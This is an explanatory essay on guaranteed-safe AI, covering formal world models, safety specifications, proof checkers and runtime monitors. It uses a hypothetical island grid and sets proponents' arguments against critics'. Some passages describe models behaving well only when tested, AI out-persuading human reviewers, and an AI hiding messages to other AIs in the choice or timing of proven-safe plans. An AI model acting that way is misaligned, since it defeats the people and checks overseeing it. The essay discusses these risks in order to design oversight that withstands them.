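# Formal specifications and world models as the place of human judgment in guaranteed-safe AI

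## What a guaranteed-safe system consists of and where people enter

Developers mostly judge an AI system's safety by what it produces. They ask people to rate its answers, or they train a second model to rate answers as those people would. They also hire testers, known as red teams, to provoke harmful behaviour, and then correct what the testers find. These are all forms of *output evaluation*, in which people, or models standing in for them, assess a system's individual answers or actions. It works only as far as human raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as AI systems take on work that few people could do themselves.

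*Guaranteed-safe AI* is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when a mathematical proof shows that the action is acceptable, or that the risk of harm stays below a stated limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common definition. The paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and brings together several research agendas that had developed separately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the idea as a research topic, likewise in a stronger form, where systems provably meet their specification, and a weaker one, where they meet it with a provable probability.

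Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing an AI system's outputs cannot produce the kind of numerical safety estimate that regulators expect for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because testers learn only about the cases they try. They note that OpenAI spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only there. They propose a research agenda instead, and acknowledge that building the models, writing the specifications and finding the proofs at scale are all still hard problems.

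### From a proposed plan to an approved one

The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A *safety specification* states formally which effects are acceptable, often with a permitted probability of violation. A *verifier* uses the world model to check whether an action or system meets the specification. Ideally it produces a *proof certificate*, a record of its evidence that a small trusted program can check independently.

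Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version in an appendix. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of some harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a "permissible set".

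In this definition, the world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty is *Knightian*, meaning that nobody can defend a single probability for it. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every distribution in the set. The mathematics doesn't determine the permissible set, so somebody has to choose it. The definition also doesn't restrict how the policy is produced. The policy may be a neural network that nobody can interpret, since the safety argument doesn't depend on its internals.

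In an invented example, an island has wind turbines, a diesel generator and a bank of batteries, and an AI controls the batteries in hourly steps. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout in 24 hours. ARIA (2024), the British research agency that funds work on guaranteed-safe AI systems, names balancing electricity grids as a possible application.

At midnight the AI submits a plan for the day. For each hour, the plan has a rule for how much the batteries should charge or discharge, given their charge, the wind and the demand at that moment. The verifier uses the world model to try to prove an upper bound on the probability of a blackout under the plan. The plan runs only if the verifier can prove a bound of 0.0001 or less. Otherwise, the AI has to submit another plan or leave the day to a simpler backup controller.

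A *runtime monitor* works alongside it, checking during the day that the meter readings still match the world model. When they don't, the backup controller takes over. The backup has to be a controller rather than just an off switch because switching off is often dangerous itself, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in traffic.

What would the proof look like? One standard form is a function *B* that gives a number, zero or more, for every state *s* of the grid and every hour *t*, and that meets three conditions:

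1. *B*(*s*, *t*) is at least 1 whenever *s* is a blackout.
2. For every other state, *B*(*s*, *t*) is at least as large as the average value of *B* one hour later if the batteries follow the plan. This must hold whichever of the world model's probability distributions one uses to take the average.
3. At midnight, in the grid's actual starting state, *B* is at most 0.0001.

Condition 2 ensures that the expected value of *B* never rises from one hour to the next, and condition 1 ensures that *B* reaches 1 in any blackout. The chance of a blackout during the day therefore cannot exceed the value of *B* at midnight, which condition 3 caps at 1 in 10,000. Finding such a function may take an enormous search, but checking one is routine, at least if the model has finitely many grid states, because a short program can go through the states and compare numbers.

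This difference between finding and checking lets people stop reading the AI's work. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of the ARIA programme she directs, Nora Ammann writes that certificates of this type take much less work to check than to find, so AI can do the searching while "the checker stays small and trusted". Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would need to understand those lines but wouldn't have to read the AI or its proof. Verifiers can also provide weaker evidence, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade them from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to follow). They think a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has left uncovered.

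### A guarantee about a model

People supply part of each condition on *B*: the definition of a blackout in condition 1, the world model in condition 2 and the permitted risk in condition 3. The proof takes all three as given. If the world model leaves out a possible fault, the certificate still passes every check, but that fault can cause a blackout.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking, verification and validation. In NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization* (2019), a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, verification establishes that "the product was built right" and validation that "the right product was built". For guaranteed-safe AI, *verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and this is the only checking the verifier does. *Validation* is checking that the specification and the world model express what people need them to.

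Critics of the approach object that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, accepts this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* but replies that an imperfect model can still support a true guarantee. In her example, a model implies that the temperature will be below 50, which can be true even though the model leaves open whether it will be 12 or 49.

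A model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true, and *complete* if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee needs a sound model but usually not a complete one. Designers therefore want a *sound over-approximation*, a model that may allow more possibilities than reality does but leaves out none that matter to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a precise condition for a closely related idea, the sound abstraction. If we translate any real state into the model's vocabulary and run the model one step, the outcomes it allows must include the translation of every state the real system could have moved to.

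In the island example, nobody has to predict when a given household will boil its kettle. The demand model can give only a range for demand at six in the evening, from 3 to 5 megawatts, as long as the verifier checks the plan against every pattern of demand within that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in general this way, because an accurate and readable model of people is probably out of reach.

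A loose model also rejects some safe plans. A claim that the temperature stays below 50 is enough to approve a plan if the equipment fails at 60, but not if it fails at 40. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and clearing the virus only if no pair would let it into a cell. That test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. On the island, a demand band of 0 to 50 megawatts would certainly be sound, but no plan would ever pass.

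So someone has to choose a band wide enough to include what actually happens and narrow enough to be usable. Someone also has to validate that the model really over-approximates the world, since for most of the world no proof will settle this. The paper's definition of a guaranteed-safe system allows for this difficulty, since the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification but should over-approximate them conservatively only "if feasible".

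### Two scales, and the people on them

World models and specifications come in very different grades. Dalrymple and colleagues rank both by how much safety each grade would give *if successfully implemented*, which means that a high level may be one that nobody can reach. World models run from 0 to 5. (A probabilistic causal model, in the table, is a model of which events bring about which others and with what probability.)

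| Level | World model |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the way the system works |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, open to testing by whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human domain experts have fully audited |
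| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Specifications run from 0 to 7.

| Level | Safety specification |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system's safety by intuition and preference |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
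| 3 | Hand-written formal specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | A specification in (probabilistic) logic at the top level, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | A specification composed of parts that AI has written and people have audited, every one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal specifications of comprehensive properties, at great effort |
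| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Output evaluation is at level 1 of the second scale, just above having no specification. At higher levels of that scale, people write the specification (levels 3 and 6) or audit one that an AI has written (level 5). On the scale of world models, domain experts do the auditing at level 3. Raters who evaluate outputs don't need such expertise in principle, though they may need it in practice.

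The human contribution is harder to see elsewhere. At specification level 4, a network that has learned to recognise "injury" presumably learned it from examples that somebody chose or labelled. At world-model level 2, scientists' own models serve as the test. The paper acknowledges that even the proof from physics at world-model level 4 leaves a gap, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that no physical law supplies. People or machines must infer those facts from observation. Level 5 removes the world model, and with it the need to judge one, but very few useful specifications could be guaranteed there, because they would have to hold in every possible world, including one where the island's turbines, generator and batteries all fail in the same hour whatever the AI does.

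A single system can mix levels. The island's specification would be at level 3, since "no blackout" is a limited property that an engineer can write down. The batteries' electronics might one day have a model at level 4. Because demand depends on people, its model would probably reach level 3 at best, with an AI drafting it from past meter readings and engineers who know the island reviewing it.

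### The decisions left on the island

With the gate in place nobody on the island has to approve the AI's daily plan. They do have to settle the following.

- What counts as a blackout. The AI could keep the hospital running by cutting off one village for twenty minutes. If the definition covers only a loss of power to the whole island, a plan that does this every evening passes.
- The number. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per day, if the AI uses all of it, means about one blackout in 27 years. The number is the *risk threshold*, the highest probability of a stated harm that the specification permits, and no calculation shows that 27 years is long enough.
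- The demand model. Somebody must accept that the band is wide enough for a heatwave or a festival, or for the summer when half the island buys electric cars.
- The list of possible faults. A turbine may trip or a battery cell fail, and a storm may bring down a line. Someone decides whether the model also includes two of these at once, or a fault that has never happened on the island.
- The trusted proof checker. If it contains a bug, it may accept a certificate that proves nothing. People have to read it, or have good reason to trust those who did.

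The smaller choices that depend on these include the 24-hour window, the meters that supply the starting state, and the size of the discrepancy at which the runtime monitor activates the backup.

With output evaluation, the same engineers would instead review each daily plan as it came, 365 a year with 8,760 hourly settings in total, or rate a sample for the AI to learn from. Even if conditions never changed, they would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a blackout to claim with 95% confidence that the daily risk was under 1 in 10,000.

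A proof can provide that figure on the first night if the five decisions are right. Those decisions then apply to every plan until somebody revises them. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants people to audit those. Researchers who accept this description of the design still disagree about what it gains, mainly because they disagree about whether these decisions are easier to get right than judgments of the AI's outputs.

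## The case that judging specifications is easier than judging outputs

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI believe that the decisions left to people are the easier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the most ambitious version of this idea in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI would discover the necessary algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification. People would write the proof checker and, with an AI's help, the specification.

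Tegmark and Omohundro insist on proof because of a result in logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the property. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, the property can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find a way to do it.

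This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely, though the proof of a true property may be too long for anyone to find. It doesn't carry over to the island, where the axioms are the world model and a missing proof may only mean that the model is loose. If the model allows demand anywhere from 0 to 50 megawatts, no plan can be proved safe, yet the lights may stay on for years. Omohundro later made a weaker claim in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, saying that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe.

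Even if proof is necessary, people might write bad specifications. Proponents give six arguments for trusting people to write good ones, but each needs an additional premise.

### One document for any number of plans

An AI can write plans faster than people can read them. Suppose the island's engineers have 240 working hours a year for safety. Reviewing all 365 daily plans would give them about 40 minutes for each. If a verifier checks the plans instead, they can spend all 240 hours on the definition of a blackout, the demand band and the list of faults, even if the AI submits a new plan every minute.

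This saves work only if the specification and the model are much simpler than the behaviour they govern. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are less complex than a policy that plays well. Likewise, the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They treat whether the same holds in a given domain as an empirical question. Both examples are favourable. People made up the rules of chess, so the rules can't leave out anything about chess, whereas a model of the island's weather can be incomplete.

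Sometimes the formal rule is short because it relies on judgments that people make separately. In the same comment, Omohundro explains that he and Tegmark never wanted an automatic system to work out which DNA sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board, for instance, would list the safe sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything else. The rule takes one line, but the list may be long, and every new sequence a laboratory wants needs another judgment.

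### Terms that outsiders can read

Outsiders can challenge little in output evaluation, because the raters' standards are partly in their heads and partly in a model trained on their ratings. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer the practice of industries where a developer must state every assumption behind the claim that a system meets its risk threshold. Regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. On the island, that debate could happen before the AI controls any batteries.

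Constitutional AI also uses written rules, in that developers train a model to follow a list of principles in ordinary language. Ammann objects that it isn't clear how the list translates into behaviour. In a guaranteed-safe system, the verifier checks each plan directly against the specification, so an amendment applies from the next plan onward.

Explicit terms could also help parties that distrust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues point to nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing. Ammann adds that cryptography could let a data centre operator prove, without revealing sensitive information, that it stayed under an agreed computing limit.

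An audit does little good if the auditors miss the error. Ammann expects AI to help by generating surprising implications of a draft specification. It might show the islanders an evening on which one village goes dark for twenty minutes, and point out that the draft doesn't count this as a blackout. They would still be judging an example, as raters do, but their answer would change the rule for every later plan. Openness also carries a risk, because an attacker can use a published list of the faults that a grid can survive to find where it is weak.

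### Paying once

A developer who relies on tests has to repeat them for each new AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect much of the cost of guaranteed-safe AI to be a one-time expense of working out the specifications and verification methods. Verifying another system should then cost much less, which would make developers less tempted to cut corners on safety.

If the specification and model take *M* days of work, verifying one AI takes *v* days, and testing one takes *e* days, the approach saves work once there are more than *M*/(*e* − *v*) AIs. Suppose the island's specification and model take 600 days, and each new controller then takes 5 days to verify instead of 60 to test. The approach then saves work overall starting with the eleventh controller.

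This depends on keeping the world model separate from the AI, as it is in the design Ammann describes in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A separate model of the island can be kept when the controller is replaced, while one inside the controller's network would be lost. Even a separate model is harder to reuse in another place. Ammann expects wide coverage to come from many narrow applications that share a workflow, so the next island could reuse the tools and the proof checker but would need its own demand band.

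Civil engineers similarly developed theory that they could reuse for each new bridge. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. But a capable AI, unlike a bridge, might search for situations that its specification or world model leaves out.

### Harms to avoid

A safety specification doesn't have to describe everything people want. This argument rests on a conjecture that Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) calls the "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). The hypothesis is that people can understand some set of features of possible futures such that keeping all of them near zero makes an existential catastrophe unlikely. *Safety first*, an online essay about the hypothesis, explains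 that safety only requires that actively harmful outcomes don't occur, which is "hopefully" easier than full alignment with human values.

Ammann applies the idea to engineering by separating the states a system should reach from those it must avoid. The island's batteries should be half full at dawn, and the island must not have a blackout. Only the second requirement belongs in the safety specification, which can sometimes be narrower still. In one design she describes, the verifier proves only that the backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. On the island, this might mean that the batteries always hold enough charge for the backup controller to take over.

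Dalrymple and colleagues add that designers can define safety for a whole system even when they can't define it for the parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can define a collision. They also exclude open-ended goals. A system must be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that it gains nothing by doing more.

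A specification that lists only a few harms leaves many others uncovered. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, another online post, quotes Dalrymple on a way to define harm through boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. A system that respects those boundaries could protect people from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the body. The post also questions whether any finite set of rules would be enough. If none would be, the specification would have to expand towards the full account of human values that the short list was meant to avoid.

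### A checker that nobody can persuade

People who evaluate an AI's outputs read what it wrote, and a capable AI may be good at persuading them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an adversary can easily manipulate beliefs and fabricate evidence, and might also bribe or blackmail whoever is in charge. A proof checker compares strings of symbols with fixed rules, so persuasion and fatigue don't affect it, and it rejects an invalid proof however capable the AI that wrote it.

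In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI can sway human judgment. In three of their four experiments, people in online surveys rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. AI shifted opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each. It still beat the 43 debaters who came back after practising against it. In the fourth experiment, AI increased donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

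The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and only matched the coached debaters. Its audience was poor at noticing errors. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

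The participants were members of the public discussing politics, not engineers reviewing a plan, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the persuasion of auditors only as a concern. The effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time they contacted people again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a reviewer who has to approve a plan the same day. Slowing the AI down would give reviewers some protection, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters. The study therefore supports Tegmark and Omohundro's worry about relying on people to judge AI-written arguments. The two propose that an AI help people write the specification, but the study gives no reason to think people would resist AI-written arguments any better while doing that.

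Persuasion doesn't work on a proof checker, but an AI can still hide something in a plan that has been proven safe. If thousands of battery plans meet the specification, the AI can choose one whose pattern of settings carries a message to another AI or influences a person who reads the plan. This is called steganography.

Ammann's remedy is to require a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. Let *S*(*x*) mean that *x* solves the task and meets the safety specification. The AI must submit an answer *a* with proofs that *S*(*a*) holds and that any *y* satisfying *S* equals *a*. It can then only submit *a* or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. The proofs could be worded in many ways, so only the checker should read them.

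Many useful tasks, however, have more than one right answer. If each of the 24 hourly battery settings could take either of two values without harm, there would be 2²⁴ acceptable plans, or about 17 million. The AI's choice among them could carry 24 bits of information, enough for three characters of text. The engineers could make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest safe plan, with a rule for ties. But the AI would then have to prove that no safe plan is cheaper, which is usually much harder than proving that one plan is safe.

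Ammann also allows a looser version, which caps the entropy of the AI's choice, the number of bits of information it could convey. Even one bit per answer adds up to 365 bits over a year of daily answers. Readers of her essay raised two further problems. An AI that can vary how quickly it answers can also convey information that way. One reader also asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the uniqueness requirement. Her essay doesn't include an estimate.

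### Assumptions in writing

The world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". They give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention. This suggests a low failure rate, but the rate may not stay low if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. The assumption that other drivers will keep behaving the same way is hidden in the mileage figure. A world model has to describe those drivers, and a runtime monitor can compare the description with the traffic.

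Ammann claims only that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches. Writing the assumptions down does help if somebody reads and tests them, but modellers can only write down the assumptions they know they are making. If nobody on the island has thought of ice on the turbine blades, the model will probably exclude it implicitly, with no line for a reviewer to object to.

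### What only evidence can settle

Several of these premises are empirical claims that will need testing. One is that specifications stay short enough to read. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications become harder to write as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. Another is that readers find the errors in a specification. Researchers can measure this by giving people specifications with known mistakes and counting how many they catch.

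The case also requires that people can build sound models of the settings where they want to use AI. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that seriously threatens humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such an AI would only need to be right about its own plan, and its knowledge might be in a form that nobody can read. Ammann's example of a workable abstraction is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose developers trained it in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. It had no certified bound on its error, however, so Ammann suggests using a runtime monitor to detect when the real ball behaves differently.

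## The case that the burden has only been moved

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build sound models of the settings that matter most. If they are right, people who stop judging an AI's outputs will have to judge a world model instead, and they will have no better grounds for confidence.

### Four layers and the gaps between them

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing researcher who joined the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking only for himself. He separates four layers, which on the island would be as follows.

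- Properties: what should always or never be true. There must be no blackout.
- Specification: what the system does. This is the plan for the day, with its hourly rules for the batteries.
- Implementation: the code and electronics that carry out the plan.
- Reality: the actual batteries, cables, weather and islanders.

The safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI belongs with his properties, because it sets limits on the outcome and leaves the plan to the AI.

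Each layer can fail to match the next. A plan may be clear and complete and still lead to a blackout. The code may contain a bug and carry out a different plan. Or correct code may send the right command to a battery with a dead cell. Conventional software verification checks the code for bugs, while the verifier in a guaranteed-safe system checks the plan itself and relies on the world model to predict what the plan would cause.

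Hatfield-Dodds therefore tells proponents that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince him that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and arguing directly about whether each would be a problem.

His own testing library, Hypothesis, which he says about a million developers use, checks properties directly against the implementation, so nobody has to write a full specification. A developer writes down a property, and the library runs the real program on randomised inputs to look for a violation. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

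### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the other main critique that Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail. The proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even software failures caused by a short circuit or a defective transistor.

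Dickson puts the historical failure rate of Mars missions at about half and cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

The example shows what the engineers verified, which may be less than they could have verified. A guaranteed-safe lander would come with a world model of the descent, including wind and failing parts, meant to cover the other 80% of the risk. Dickson answers that nobody has such a thing. A proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if anyone could produce one, we should expect to have seen it. Developers of self-driving cars have had the money and the motive to produce such a proof. They verify properties of the onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

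This is fairly good evidence about what human modellers could do given the effort modelling has required so far. It is weaker evidence about the future if AI greatly reduces that effort, as Ammann expects. Dickson thinks that AI will mostly help with proofs, while the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann reports that the success rate of AI provers on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. That supports her optimism about proof search, but it also strengthens Dickson's point, because as proofs take less work, modelling makes up more of the work that remains.

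Ammann also relies on runtime monitors to catch a wrong model before it does damage. This suits the island, where a backup controller can take over from the AI, but a lander halfway through its descent has few safe states to switch to.

Even a perfect model of a machine may not match the physical machine. Dickson points out that somebody would have to check the circuit boards for manufacturing defects and back doors. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system, though she agrees that people would also need reason to trust the hardware. Here the burden clearly does move, from whoever would have judged the machine's behaviour to whoever inspects the machine.

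### Ranges in place of exact values

Most of Dickson's other objections concern exactness. He complains that a proof can only be about a severely simplified picture of the world. Ammann replies that the model can be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system could do, and possibly some things it couldn't.

He also argues that even a correct model is useless without detailed data about the starting state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If predicting how a virus will affect a person requires a complete description of that person, such predictions are a long way off.

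Ammann answers that complete data matter only for exact predictions. On the island, suppose the meter puts the batteries at 60% of capacity at midnight and is accurate to within 2 percentage points. Let *S*₀ be the set of all grid states that fit the readings, with the charge anywhere from 58% to 62%. The proof described earlier used a function *B* that had to be at most 0.0001 in the actual starting state. The verifier can instead require

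*B*(*s*, midnight) ≤ 0.0001 for every *s* in *S*₀.

The bound then holds for any of these states, but someone still has to be confident that the actual charge lies in the range. If the meter has drifted by 5 points, the certificate will still pass and may be worthless. A wider range protects against this, but more plans will be rejected.

Dickson's remaining complaint is that advocates promise failure rates of 0% for AI systems in the physical world. He would find rough estimates much more reasonable. Ammann thinks these are not the only options. Some proofs establish a plain fact, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time. Others establish a bound, such as at most a 1% chance that a component gets hotter than 15°C. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate will approach a correct bound if the computer runs for long enough. It doesn't guarantee anything about the estimate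 at the point when someone stops the computer, because the calculation may not yet have covered some important possibility.

Hatfield-Dodds had a similar argument with other researchers earlier, part of which is preserved in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. To show how little theorem-proving could do for AI safety, he offered $1,000 for solving a problem he considered far easier. The task was to find the largest possible change in a probability that an image classifier assigns when it reads handwritten digits. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked whether he would really refuse a bound and insist on the exact maximum. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, objected that nobody wanted theorems about specific datasets. She wanted theorems that follow from general assumptions about the world and people, such as that people are approximately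 rational.

Hatfield-Dodds clarified that he agreed formal specification is a substantial advance over informal arguments, but "only as good as the assumptions". This is close to Ammann's view. The proponents have the stronger argument on exactness, since a guarantee doesn't need a perfect model or perfect data, but it does need ranges that somebody can vouch for.

### Models too loose to use

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't think anyone can find ranges that are wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he calls it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous sound (over)approximations are feasible". He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, and they offered him co-authorship, but he doesn't believe its core claims.

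A model is vacuous if it is so loose that no useful plan can pass, as when the island's demand band is 0 to 50 megawatts. A band of 3 to 5 megawatts is plausibly both sound and usable, since the engineers have years of meter readings. It's much less clear what the equivalent band would be for an AI that talks to people.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who broadly agrees with Hatfield-Dodds, raises this point in a comment. Ammann wants guaranteed-safe AI to handle systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and Shah asks her what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like.

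Another reader suggested one under Ammann's essay: people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than *N* bits of information. If each answer carries at most one bit, nobody may use the AI more than *N* times. A verifier could check this limit easily, but the reader conceded that nobody knows a safe value of *N*. The safe value presumably also depends on the period, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may do more harm than the same number over a year. If it were 1,000, the AI could give a person 1,000 yes-or-no answers or about 125 characters of text. The yes-or-no answers might be valuable if the questions were hard enough, but such a system couldn't do most of what people now use AI for.

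David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, who posts online as davidad, takes this danger seriously. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he describes paralysis, where the AI does nothing, as the most likely way for his agenda to fail. But he thinks people could specify some valuable tasks without causing paralysis. His example is a team of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that speak to people only from a highly structured script. In effect, he makes the model manageable by restricting the task. The script, for example, greatly reduces how much human psychology the model has to cover.

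An idle AI does no direct harm, but it puts its owners under pressure. If no plan passes with a demand band of 0 to 50 megawatts, the engineers will want to narrow the band until one does. They may have better data, or they may have paid for the controller and want to use it, and the proof check will not show which.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about current AI in general when they argue that it is needed. He grants that these are often different people. He calls the approach "vaporware" and says he would love to see a demonstration that might prove him wrong. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects that could test the approach were under way. Neither side could point to a worked example in an open setting. Hatfield-Dodds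 hasn't shown that useful sound models are impossible there, but anyone who wants to rely on such a model would have to produce one first.

### Proving that DNA is harmless

The two sides have argued in most detail about DNA synthesisers, machines that assemble DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds interprets this as a demand for proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He says biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body is, that about 40% of the RNA is unknown, and that researchers recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known purpose. A proof would also need quantum chemistry far more advanced than today's.

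Dickson reaches the same conclusion by looking at simulations. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell made of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Both critics are right about the claim they attack. To prove a sequence harmless, one would have to consider every way it could be used on every kind of person. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't be enough, because nobody could list all the uses.

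But proponents can settle for smaller claims. A proof based on Omohundro's list of approved sequences involves no biology. The list has its own gap if customers can join two approved fragments in a lab to make something nobody approved. The biosafety board would then have to judge combinations as well as single sequences.

Ammann keeps some biology in the proof, but much less than Dickson thinks necessary. She accepts that nobody can predict how many times an infected person will cough. Her test of whether any viral protein can get a virus into a human cell only needs a model of each pair of viral and surface proteins, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. With, say, 30 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, that would mean 150,000 small simulations, which is a large job but far smaller than simulating a body.

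Because the test would also forbid some gene therapies, she suggests a way to relax it. Laboratories would stockpile antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the proteins the test flags. Synthesisers would refuse only the fragments for which no antibody can work, and a monitoring system would check the environment for the rest. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities.

The antibodies would change what the guarantee covers. A virus that passes the original test cannot get into a cell, but one that passes the more permissive version may be able to. Safety would then depend on whether monitoring detects the virus in time and whether the right antibody works and reaches the patient. Someone would need to model those things too, and hospitals and supply chains are probably harder to model than a patch of membrane.

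The test would also miss some harms. It concerns viruses that enter human cells, so it wouldn't stop someone from ordering a gene that lets a bacterium produce a toxin, or a virus that kills wheat. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, so the sequence wouldn't need a protein to get in.

Checking one pair of proteins at a time could miss a virus that needs several of its proteins to work together, as herpes simplex does. Designers could flag every viral protein that merely binds to a human one, but this would ban an even larger number of useful sequences.

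The critics' objection rules out a proof of harmlessness, but the proponents' reply shows that less ambitious proofs are conceivable. For each such proof, people must still decide whether the proven property is close enough to the harm they care about. A biosafety board that takes "cannot enter human cells" to mean "safe" could have a correct proof and still approve a toxin that does harm without entering them.

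### What the proof adds

Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson establish that a guarantee inherits the faults of its model. We can put this in a short formula. Let ε be the bound in the certificate, δ the probability that the model leaves out something that matters, and *q* the probability of harm if it does. Harm can occur when the model is sound, with a probability of at most ε, or when it isn't. In total,

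P(harm) ≤ ε + δ*q*.

On the island, the certified risk of a blackout, ε, is 0.0001 per day. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of their model, so that the chance it is wrong, δ, is 0.01, and that a wrong model would lead to a blackout on one day in ten. The total risk is then about 0.0011 per day, eleven times the certified figure. A faster computer or a better prover could reduce ε to almost nothing, but the total would stay near 0.001. Most of the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong, and the engineers' estimate of that chance doesn't come from the proof.

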